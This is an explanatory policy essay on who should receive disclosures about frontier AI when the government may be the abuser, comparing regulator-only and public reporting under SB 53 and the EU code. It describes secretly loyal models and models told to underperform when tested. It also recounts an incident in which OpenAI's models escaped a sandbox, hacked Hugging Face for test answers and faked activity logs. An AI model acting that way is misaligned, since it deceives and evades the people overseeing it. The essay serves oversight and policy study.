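# Public or regulator-only disclosure of AI when the government may be the abuser

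## Why it matters who receives the information

The companies that build advanced AI systems and the government agencies that use them know things about those systems that outsiders do not, including what a system can do, who gives it instructions, and for what purpose. Disclosure means sharing some of that knowledge outside the organisation that holds it. A law that requires disclosure has to name a recipient, which may be a government agency, a legislative committee, a court, an auditor or the public.

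Disclosure designs range from regulator-only reporting, where a developer reports in confidence to one government agency and the public never sees the report, to public disclosure, where the developer publishes the information and no government body decides who may read it. A hybrid design publishes some information and sends the rest in confidence to one or more recipients.

Reporting only to a regulator keeps trade secrets and security details away from competitors and spies. But the regulator usually belongs to the executive, the branch of government that also runs the police, intelligence services and armed forces. If the executive's leaders are the ones misusing AI, the confidential report goes to their own subordinate.

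### What there is to disclose

This section concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Much of the worry is about internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the organisation releases it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use their best models for AI research, including writing training code, generating training data and testing other models. It cites Anthropic's figure of an average fourfold productivity gain among its own staff from one such model, Mythos Preview.

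Outsiders see little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system, so a model used only inside the company triggers few of them. One exception is California's SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Charnock and colleagues identify four kinds of information worth having. Capabilities include scores on standard tests and the share of computing power that goes to internal models. Usage means the tasks a model performs and how long it works without human direction. Safety mitigations are monitoring and other safeguards, and the results of attempts to defeat them. Governance covers prohibited uses, internal reporting channels, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

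That list is aimed at accidents and rogue AI systems as much as at rogue people. To catch a person abusing power, an outsider most needs to know who is using the system, for what, and with how much computing power. Test scores show only what somebody could do with the system. When the user is a government, the developer may not know how the system is being used, because the agency holds that information.

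### How AI could help a small group take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. The paper argues that even dictators have long been constrained by their need for soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or expose it, and that AI good enough to replace these people removes the constraint. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and describes three ways a small group, or one person, could exploit it.

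A government could abuse AI by making it openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and point out that soldiers already do. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that the US Constitution was plainly designed to prevent a private army of this kind, but that he could not be confident a line-by-line reading would forbid it. Loyal AI in civilian offices would also help such a leader, since it could carry out surveillance or selective prosecutions that human officials might balk at.

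Rulers may not be able to do this. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) grants that AI could free autocrats from depending on untrustworthy subordinates, either by watching them more closely or by replacing them. But he also retells a Stanisław Lem fable in which a paranoid king merges his whole capital into himself, and his own dreams then conspire against him. The machines may betray the ruler as the henchmen did. That possibility offers everyone else little protection, though. Davidson argued in the same interview that a president who wrongly believed his robot army was loyal could still stage the coup, and would lose control to the machines afterwards.

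A second way is to hide the AI's loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are best placed to arrange this. A chief executive could have obedient AI systems build a secretly disloyal next generation, which would build the one after that, and so on until one was deployed in the army. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the sophisticated version as a model that schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. It also reports that more than 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily, so such a model could act in many parts of the government.

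The remaining way is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep for themselves AI that is far stronger than anyone else's. In one of the report's examples, only a president and a few other senior officials have access to the most advanced hacking tools, while the military is increasingly replacing soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks into many military AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. People with such access could also hide their advantage by telling the model to underperform when outsiders test it.

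When asked how likely this is in the United States, Davidson said 10%, called the number "very made up", and then wondered whether it should be higher, since company leaders and the executive each offer a separate path. Nobody has data that would settle the question, but history gives some guidance on where to look. The report counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military coups rarely happen in mature democracies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of the military, notes that democracies now decline more often because executives enlarge their own powers.

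### Why such plans usually need secrecy

Disclosure can stop only threats that depend on concealment, such as a hidden loyalty or a secret build-up of weapons. Raising an army used to take many people a long time, and somebody would notice. AI could make the work faster and leave fewer witnesses, but the plotters would still be vulnerable at the start, while they were weaker than the police and the armed forces.

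Davidson draws another reason from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers in a military coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters with a tenth of the army can win if they seize the radio station, announce that the coup has succeeded, and nobody contradicts them. They lose if the other nine-tenths know in advance that they all oppose the coup. If Singh is right, it matters whether people who know about a plot also know that others know about it. Publishing the information can give them that assurance, but telling a regulator in confidence cannot.

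A leader can sometimes abuse power without secrecy. Davidson expects heads of state to rely little on AI systems with hidden loyalties, because they can openly demand loyalty and call it proper. His main example of an executive coup, Venezuela's slide from democracy to authoritarian rule, happened over years and largely in public. A disclosure rule does little against a leader who acts openly and has enough support, but it helps reveal what such a leader would still rather hide, such as which opponents an AI system is used to watch or how capable the system has become.

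### What a report must survive

For a report to stop an abuse of power, five things have to happen:

1. Someone who knows the facts reports them truthfully.
2. The report reaches a person outside the plot.
3. That person understands what it means.
4. He or she acts on it, or passes it to someone who can.
5. All this happens while there is still time.

If any one of these steps fails, the whole process fails. Two kinds of failure are capture and suppression. Capture occurs when the party that a recipient exists to check controls that recipient, whether through appointment, money, pressure or shared interest. This makes a supposed outsider part of the scheme. Suppression occurs when someone blocks, buries, classifies or ignores a report that has already been made.

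Time may be the scarcest of the five. Davidson and colleagues observe that companies already use models internally for months before release. If AI comes to speed up AI research, an ordinary lead could become an overwhelming one within a few months, and even an honest annual report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

### Four scenarios

Where the chain breaks depends on who the abuser is.

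In scenario A, company leaders act alone and the government is the defender. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, imagines a leading company that keeps its best AI to itself or sells the government a model loyal to the chief executive. Regulator-only reporting works fairly well here because the regulator is outside the plot and the state has investigators, courts and, as a last resort, soldiers. However, the plotters write the report and can lie in it, and officials with weaker AI may not see through it. The plotters can lie in a public report too, but an employee has a better chance of recognising the lie there, since employees will probably never see a confidential report. People who read a public report cannot search a data centre themselves. They have to persuade the government to do it, and meanwhile competitors learn what the company is doing. Charnock and colleagues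 warn that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could lead rivals to speed up their own.

Scenario B reverses the roles, with the executive abusing AI and the company unwilling or unaware. A confidential report to the regulator now goes to a body that answers to the abuser. It may do harm by showing the executive what the company has noticed and perhaps who objected. Publication would get a warning to judges, legislators and voters, but an unaware company has no warning to give, and an unwilling one has reason to fear giving it. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. A rule that binds only developers therefore leaves a gap in this scenario, and closing it requires making agencies disclose their own use of AI.

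In scenario C, the company's leaders and the executive act together. If reports go only to a regulator, the conspirators both write and read them. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* says that under secrecy, only corporate leaders and some chosen members of the executive would read the reports. It notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was hidden from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. A duty to publish is weak here too, because the company can publish falsehoods and the executive can decline to enforce the law. But publication gives staff, auditors and rival companies a statement to check against what they know, and a due date, so that a missing report is itself a sign that something may be wrong. A far more drastic scheme, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would have American and Chinese monitors record every step in the training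 of frontier models and publish the record. The plan says this would expose hidden loyalties unless the two governments colluded.

In scenario D, nobody inside abuses the AI, but rivals or attackers want its secrets. Honest reports to an honest regulator work here, and the main risks are that the agency leaks them or has too few staff to understand them. Publication also works, but it gives attackers the same information as everyone else. AI 2040 guesses that about 67% of advances in AI algorithms would leak under its plan for near-total openness, against 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site that released redacted reports, and 14% if neither people nor information could leave. It calls these estimates very rough and disclaims expertise in security. The figures also concern the publication of code and research, which is much more than most disclosure rules would require. A statement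 of who may use a model would help an attacker far less.

Regulator-only reporting therefore works best in scenarios A and D and worst in B and C. Lawmakers cannot write a separate rule for each scenario, because nobody will know at the time which one is under way, and the executive may be the defender this year and the abuser after the next election.

### The short case for each side

People who favour confidential reporting can argue that most governments are usually the defender, and that a rule should suit the ordinary case. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and demand details that no company would publish. Companies may also be more candid in private. AI 2040 favours publication but concedes that it could produce "safety theater", in which developers avoid tests whose results might embarrass them. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards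 they propose, and such a leader could also attack a law that requires publication.

The case for publication is that nobody has to guess correctly who will be honest. Publication also protects honest officials. *AI 2040* compares a corrupt regulator that punishes companies it dislikes with a fair regulator that companies falsely accuse of doing so. When the evidence is confidential, neither the public nor a court can easily tell the two apart. The problem is current in the United States, where in August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing frontier models without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

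Few people on either side want everything secret or everything public. Considering only the risk of coups, Davidson and colleagues would ideally publish all the information, but they accept exceptions where publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or give away intellectual property. In those cases they want the information to go to executive officials, expert bodies, legislators from all major parties, and a significant number of the company's employees. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. How much protection their approach gives in scenarios B and C depends on which details are left out of the summaries and whether any of the third parties is outside the executive's control.

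## Sorting information by the cost of publishing and the cost of hiding it

A developer's report on an AI system might include the number of employees who can use it, its score on a hacking test, and a description of an unfixed flaw in its safeguards. These should not all go to the same readers. If a law only requires "disclosure," whoever writes the report decides who sees what, so the law's drafters need to specify who receives each kind of information.

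The designer can sort each item by asking what a rival, an attacker or an abuser could do with it if the developer published it, and which of the four scenarios could go unnoticed if it stayed secret. An item that is low-risk to publish and dangerous to hide belongs in public. If it is dangerous to publish and fairly harmless to hide, one confidential recipient is enough. If it is dangerous both to publish and to hide, the designer can break it into smaller pieces, or send it in confidence to several recipients, at least one of them outside the executive.

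The harm from publishing information depends on who reads it. Rivals want to copy or overtake the developer, and attackers want to steal the model or get around its safeguards. An abuser wants to know what the watchers can see, so a detailed account of how the alarms work helps him. The harm from hiding information depends on the scenario: company leaders acting alone (A), the executive acting alone (B), the two acting together (C), or outsiders trying to steal from honest insiders (D).

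### What publication costs a developer

Charnock and colleagues work through the risks of publishing for each of their four categories of information about internal use.

The worry about disclosing capabilities is commercial. Revealing a model's family, or how much computing power it gets, could tell rivals about a new training run long before release. They suggest disclosing the family to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. For computing power, they suggest publishing only a summary. If even a summary might set off a race, the figures would go in confidence to regulators, or to third parties who sign non-disclosure agreements.

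A list of the tasks a model performs could show competitors how the company builds its products, so the public would get broad descriptions, such as "coding assistance". Trusted third parties would learn where in the training process the company uses the model and how much the model does unsupervised.

Among safety measures, the paper distinguishes training methods that shape a model's behaviour from monitors that catch violations. Describing the training methods reveals few weaknesses, but a detailed description of a monitor may show an attacker how to evade it, so those details would go to third parties by encrypted transfer.

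The main risk of publishing governance information is that it could embarrass the company, which may also discourage the company from examining itself. The paper proposes publishing an outline and giving details, such as which employees can use the models, only to regulators and third parties.

A separate set of ratings is broadly similar. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and rates how sensitive each would be. It rates test scores low because companies like to advertise good ones, though they may leave out bad ones. It rates lists of what AI systems may do without human approval "moderate to high", along with incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the company's research. It rates the breakdown of computing power by activity high, and in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing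 even their training compute.

All these ratings count embarrassment as a cost of publishing. It is one for the company, but for everyone else it is often the reason to publish. A rule's designer should count it only where it would make companies less willing to investigate themselves.

Charnock and colleagues also pick four disclosures to start with, because they offer a large benefit at little cost to companies:

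- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures are in place
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

These are good choices for catching a misbehaving model, but none shows who is using it. The short list omits the question about staff access, which the authors say helps outsiders judge how concentrated control has become.

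### Who receives the details

Under this scheme, sensitive details go to independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, or to regulators, such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the European Union's AI Office. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. But until the risks of publishing are clearer, the paper leaves developers to decide what goes into the public report and what into the private one, so in scenarios A and C the abuser would decide.

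An earlier proposal would give the public less information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each company set up a board to decide whether employees may start using a new model, which of them may use it, and for what. The board would share information with two groups. Employees who use the model would receive a description of its abilities and the rules for using it. A government agency would receive these too, along with the safeguards, a joint emergency plan and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

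The agency becomes involved once internal use is a matter of national security. In high-stakes cases it could "vet and veto" some of the company's decisions. The paper also describes a stronger version for models above a certain capability level, in which government officials make up the board. The public would learn only about general safety practices, who sits on the board and how oversight works. The paper's main reason for this limit is that more detail could fuel a race between developers.

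Neither paper considers that the government might be the abuser. Charnock and colleagues mention only misuse by people inside the company. Stix and colleagues discuss AI-enabled coups at some length, but in their example a company executive and a few trusted researchers plot against the elected government. In a footnote, they acknowledge that companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control, but they set this possibility aside because many of the concerns would remain the same. Even if so, the remedy would have to differ, because the developer writing the report and the agency reading it would both answer to the same government.

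If the executive is the abuser, several parts of the Stix proposal would help it. An agency with a veto could block a model that refuses illegal orders and approve one that obeys them. A board of officials could remove employees likely to object by requiring security clearances, which the executive grants. The anonymous whistleblower channel that the paper recommends would pass reports to the board and, where necessary, to government agencies. The paper also suggests that governments reward cooperative companies with energy and protection, which a government could then threaten to withhold.

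Charnock and colleagues' scheme holds up better, partly by luck. The regulators they name as examples do not answer to the US president, and METR does not answer to any government. However, their proposal covers only models that developers use internally for tasks such as AI research and training. It would not require an agency to report using a model to watch journalists.

Other proposals also assume that government can be trusted with secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours public transparency, but it also cites commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which reserve further detail for trusted actors, including the companies' home governments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *AI Behind Closed Doors* by several of the same authors, recommends that developers report in confidence to government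 "and/or" publish. The choice between those two words matters a great deal in scenarios B and C, because a law that says "or" lets a developer comply by telling only the abuser.

The remedy is to change who receives confidential information rather than to publish everything. If an item matters in scenario B or C but is too sensitive to publish, at least one recipient should be someone the executive cannot command or dismiss.

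### Eight items and where to send them

The table below applies both questions to eight common items. The choice of recipients is a judgement, and someone who knows the security risks better might choose a different recipient for an item. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

| Item | Cost of publishing | Cost of hiding | Recipient |
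|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Low. Rivals learn who is ahead. | A, C: nobody sees a lead large enough to seize power. | The public gets results by field. Regulators and outside testers get the dangerous details. |
| Existence of an unreleased model | Moderate. Rivals learn of a training run early. | A, C: a few people keep the strongest AI to themselves. | The public, within weeks of employees starting to use it. |
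| Names and purposes of government users | Varies. Foreign attackers learn which systems an agency relies on. | B, C: the executive turns AI on its opponents. | The public gets the agency, the system and the broad purpose. Legislators or courts get secret operations. |
| Rules of use | Low, unless they reveal how monitors work. | A, B, C: a powerful user gets a quiet exception. | The public gets the rules and every change to them. |
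| Share of computing power used internally | High. Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up. | A, C: a secret project grows. | The public gets a range. A regulator and an auditor outside the executive get exact figures. |
| Safety incidents | Moderate to high. Attackers may learn of a weakness. | A, C: leaders pass off a failed plot as a glitch. D: a theft goes unexamined. | A regulator and an outside assessor get a full report at once. The public gets a summary soon after. |
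| Exploitable software flaws | High until someone repairs them. | D: the hole stays open. B: the executive saves the flaw for its own hacking. | Whoever can repair the flaw, at once. The public, after the repair. |
| Model weights or training methods | Very high, and impossible to undo. | A, B, C: a hidden loyalty goes undetected. | Outside inspectors examine them on site and take no copies. The public gets a general description. |

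Capability scores and rules of use are the easy cases, because publishing them does little harm. The rules deserve more attention than they usually get, because an employee who knows that the published rules require two people to approve a certain use can recognise a violation when a senior official asks for it on their own authority.

An unreleased model is easy to overlook because hiding it takes no effort. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often improve a released product when its problems become visible, whereas internal use does not get this scrutiny. Stix and colleagues add that a company could make very rapid progress through better software alone, without needing a new data centre, which is one of the few signs outsiders can observe.

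A developer can announce that a model exists without revealing how it works. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. Such announcements would also help outsiders monitor the government's access to models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Outsiders cannot check whether that early access has exceeded 30 days unless they know when it began.

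Government use is the most important row for scenario B and the one with the worst information. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that public records are scarcest for defence and intelligence systems, where permanent damage is also most likely. Asking the developer will not always help because, as Forethought points out, government contracts often require the company to keep no data. Forethought adds that much of the activity is secret and that legislators often lack the access or staff to examine it. It proposes requiring agencies to log their own use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records, with software that sends suspicious cases to congressional committees or to a court that oversees surveillance. It also suggests systematic requests for procurement records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for US federal agency records, subject to exemptions.

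There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If an intelligence service names the model that guides a current operation, an enemy learns what to attack. But a judge or an opposition politician would learn a lot from knowing that a tax office or a police force has bought a model, and whether it uses the model on people inside the country, while an enemy would gain very little.

Publishing incidents is often less dangerous than companies fear. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI chose to disclose. A monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. These details are enough for an outsider to judge the response, and they reveal little about how to fool the monitor.

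The risk of publishing sometimes depends mainly on timing. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rated its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way. If Anthropic had announced this while the filters were off, all of them would have learned that they could ask for help with a weapon. Publishing the story carried much less risk once the filters were running.

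Reporting software flaws to the government requires more caution than the usual advice suggests. A regulator may need to know about a serious flaw, but a government with its own hackers may prefer to use it rather than have it fixed. Reporting the flaw first to the people who can fix it limits how long anyone can exploit it.

Almost nobody proposes publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Publishing training methods is more contested, since the AI 2040 plan would do so to expose hidden loyalties. On-site inspection is a compromise that can expose a plot while protecting secrets, but only if the inspectors are trustworthy and the company shows them the model it really uses.

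### Four ways to publish at lower cost

A designer of disclosure rules who finds an item too harmful to publish in full can ask for a summary, a range, a delayed version or a redacted one. All of these keep some information from rivals and attackers, but they also give an abuser a way to hide misconduct.

**Summaries** replace details with general statements. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company stating that its AI systems cannot change production code on their own, which is much less sensitive than a full list of permissions. But vague or carefully limited wording can hide abuse. "Research assistance" could cover training a secretly loyal model, and "administrative support" could cover drawing up a list of dissidents. Pistillo and colleagues found limited wording in reports of nearly complete monitoring. Anthropic's figures covered only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI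 reported monitoring in "most" settings. Neither company is necessarily hiding anything, but a plotter could use a platform that the figures don't cover, and the summary would still be true. A rule can reduce this problem by fixing the categories in advance and requiring a description of anything outside them.

Chan and colleagues suggest another kind of summary, industry-wide averages, for confidential reports to government. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 20% of their computing power internally, and one then jumps to 70%. The industry average rises only from 20% to 30%, which a reader might mistake for a modest general trend. The average also doesn't show which company changed. Averages can help people study the pace of AI progress, but they are nearly useless for catching one company that has started a secret project.

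**Ranges** show each company separately but give less precise figures. If companies report the share of computing power they use internally in bands of 25 percentage points, one could go from 26% to 49%, almost doubling its share, while reporting the same band. The rule could require notice of any large change, even within a band. For the number of people with access to a model, the bands should be narrowest at the low end, because "fewer than 100" could mean 99 researchers or three executives, and three executives would be much more alarming.

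**Delay** lets a secret lose its commercial or military value before it comes out. This suits a software flaw or a finished operation, but it suits a plot much less, since the plotters need secrecy only until they have won. The right delay also gets shorter as AI progress speeds up. Stix and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, meaning that developers can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If a company then uses AI to raise the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, a three-month delay would hide a 73% improvement in efficiency instead of a 32% one. A delay should also end automatically on a fixed date, because an official who has to approve the release can withhold approval forever.

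**Redaction** removes particular passages and leaves the rest. Requiring a reason for each cut makes it harder to remove a passage just because it is embarrassing. But an abusive executive can always cite "national security", and a company can cite "security" almost as easily. A more useful explanation would include the kind of harm, who made the cut, and a date for reconsidering it.

Someone who has read the whole document can check whether the redactions matter. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its published review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reader who trusts METR can learn from this that the redacted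 passages do not change the conclusions, without learning what they contain.

The method depends on how much the reviewer may see and say. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the public version of the most extensive independent assessment so far left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped from the project partway through. A company can also publish a cryptographic code that would reveal any later change to the withheld text, but somebody independent still has to read the text to judge whether it was true and whether withholding it was justified.

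## Reporting to a regulator alone

When a developer withholds details from the public, the reader is usually a government employee. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a useful example because it combines public and confidential disclosure and has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations, but its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

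### What SB 53 makes public

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, and manages risks from internal use. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish the intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of its risk assessments.

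The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to read them.

Outsiders have already used the public part. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for on models with high cybersecurity risk. Whether or not the accusation was right, the group could make it only because the framework was public.

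### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers send two kinds of report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs the state's disaster response. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

The second is a report of any critical safety incident, due within 15 days of discovery. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical:

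- someone steals or tampers with model weights, and this causes death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But nobody can obtain any of these reports through a public records request. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

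Under the statute, Cal OES or the state attorney general "may" pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) described this as more certain, writing that incident reports would go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. The statute does not mention passing on the quarterly summaries of internal use, which are the reports most likely to reveal a secret build-up.

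From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, combined report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. An earlier draft required officials to publish such a summary, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law only requires them to send it.

### What the EU AI Office receives

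The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the EU's AI Act. These companies send their reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares the code with SB 53 and finds that each gives the regulator something the other does not.

For a model on the European market, the AI Office gets a detailed Model Report containing test results and a description of the model's capabilities. The developer must update the report when those capabilities change materially, for instance when the model gains new tools. California gets nothing so detailed. But for a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly gets the developer's general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents such as major cybersecurity breaches, while California gets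 a regular summary of the risks.

The gap in Europe may be smaller than it looks. The AI Act's preamble suggests that building a model into a working system can count as placing the model on the market, even if only the developer uses the system. Many internal models would then need a Model Report, but this reading is untested.

### The case for confidentiality

A company can be more candid in a confidential report than in a public one. An engineer reporting that a model evaded a monitor can name the monitor, describe the method, and admit that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. A public version would have to leave out the method, and the company's lawyers would probably remove the admission. But even in a confidential report, a company has a reason to choose its words carefully, because California's attorney general can sue over a violation.

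Regulators can also examine things that no company could safely publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, often receives models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its staff can then measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack if someone defeated its safeguards.

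The officials who read these reports are specialists. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and few journalists or legislators could do this work. But specialists are scarce, and they move between regulators and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discloses that one of its writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and that an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they can also make officials reluctant to confront a likely future employer.

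The most important advantage is that a regulator may have the power to demand documents, impose a fine or stop a model from running. SB 53 gives Cal OES little of this power. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to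 the test.

Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Even so, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED explains that the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

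That second reason is open to dispute, because the exclusion covers deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. But the deception would also have had to raise catastrophic risk materially, so the official may still have been right. Outsiders can argue about this only because the facts are public. If OpenAI had asked Cal OES for its view in confidence, nobody else would have known about the decision.

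State officials used their legal powers after the publicity. In August, Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. California then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to Abdullahi's *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). In November the state sued. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack.

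The episode supports both public and regulator-only disclosure. Publication alerted the states, but outside investigators could not get everything they needed. Mission Local notes that METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI let in, agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Their review covered 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. A regulator with subpoena power does not have to accept such terms.

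Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. It leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and relies on the government to check their claims. They regard it as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy. But they say California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

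So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the chair of the responsible committee cannot tell, the optional sharing of reports with the Legislature is not working well as a check.

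Even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These measures would fix much of what went wrong in 2026. They would also let a future governor switch off a model, so it would matter more who controls the regulator.

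### What the regulator still cannot see

Even with a wider duty to report incidents, the regulator, Cal OES, would know little about ordinary internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that under SB 53 the regulator receives summaries of risk assessments but not the test data behind them. If a company writes that its internal model poses little risk, Cal OES has no independent way to check. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see the monitoring data.

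Timing is another problem. In the paper's example, a company assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it a little every day and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. Even the quarterly summary may not show how much more capable the model has become.

A regulator may also need some information before it knows to ask for more. SB 53 does not require companies to register as frontier developers, so the state has to work out which ones the law covers. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first need to know that the developer had a model worth examining. Customers and independent researchers often provide clues that a released model is worth examining, but an internal model has neither group to do this.

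Closing these gaps would help most in scenario A, where company leaders act alone. In scenarios B and C, better information helps only if the regulator can act against the executive.

### Checking whether a regulator can withstand the executive

A designer can test a proposed regulator with four questions. Who appoints and removes its head? Who sets its budget? Who can keep its findings secret? Who can order it to stop an inquiry? If any answer is the suspected abuser, or someone the abuser can dismiss, the regulator is vulnerable. The designer should check the answers against each possible abuser separately, because an agency that can defy a president may be unable to defy a governor.

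In the United States, the answer to the first question changed in 2026. For about 90 years, Congress could protect some federal regulators by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), after President Trump had dismissed two commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court voted 6–3 and explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, a law firm's summary, says the ruling also applies to other multi-member agencies that exercise executive power.

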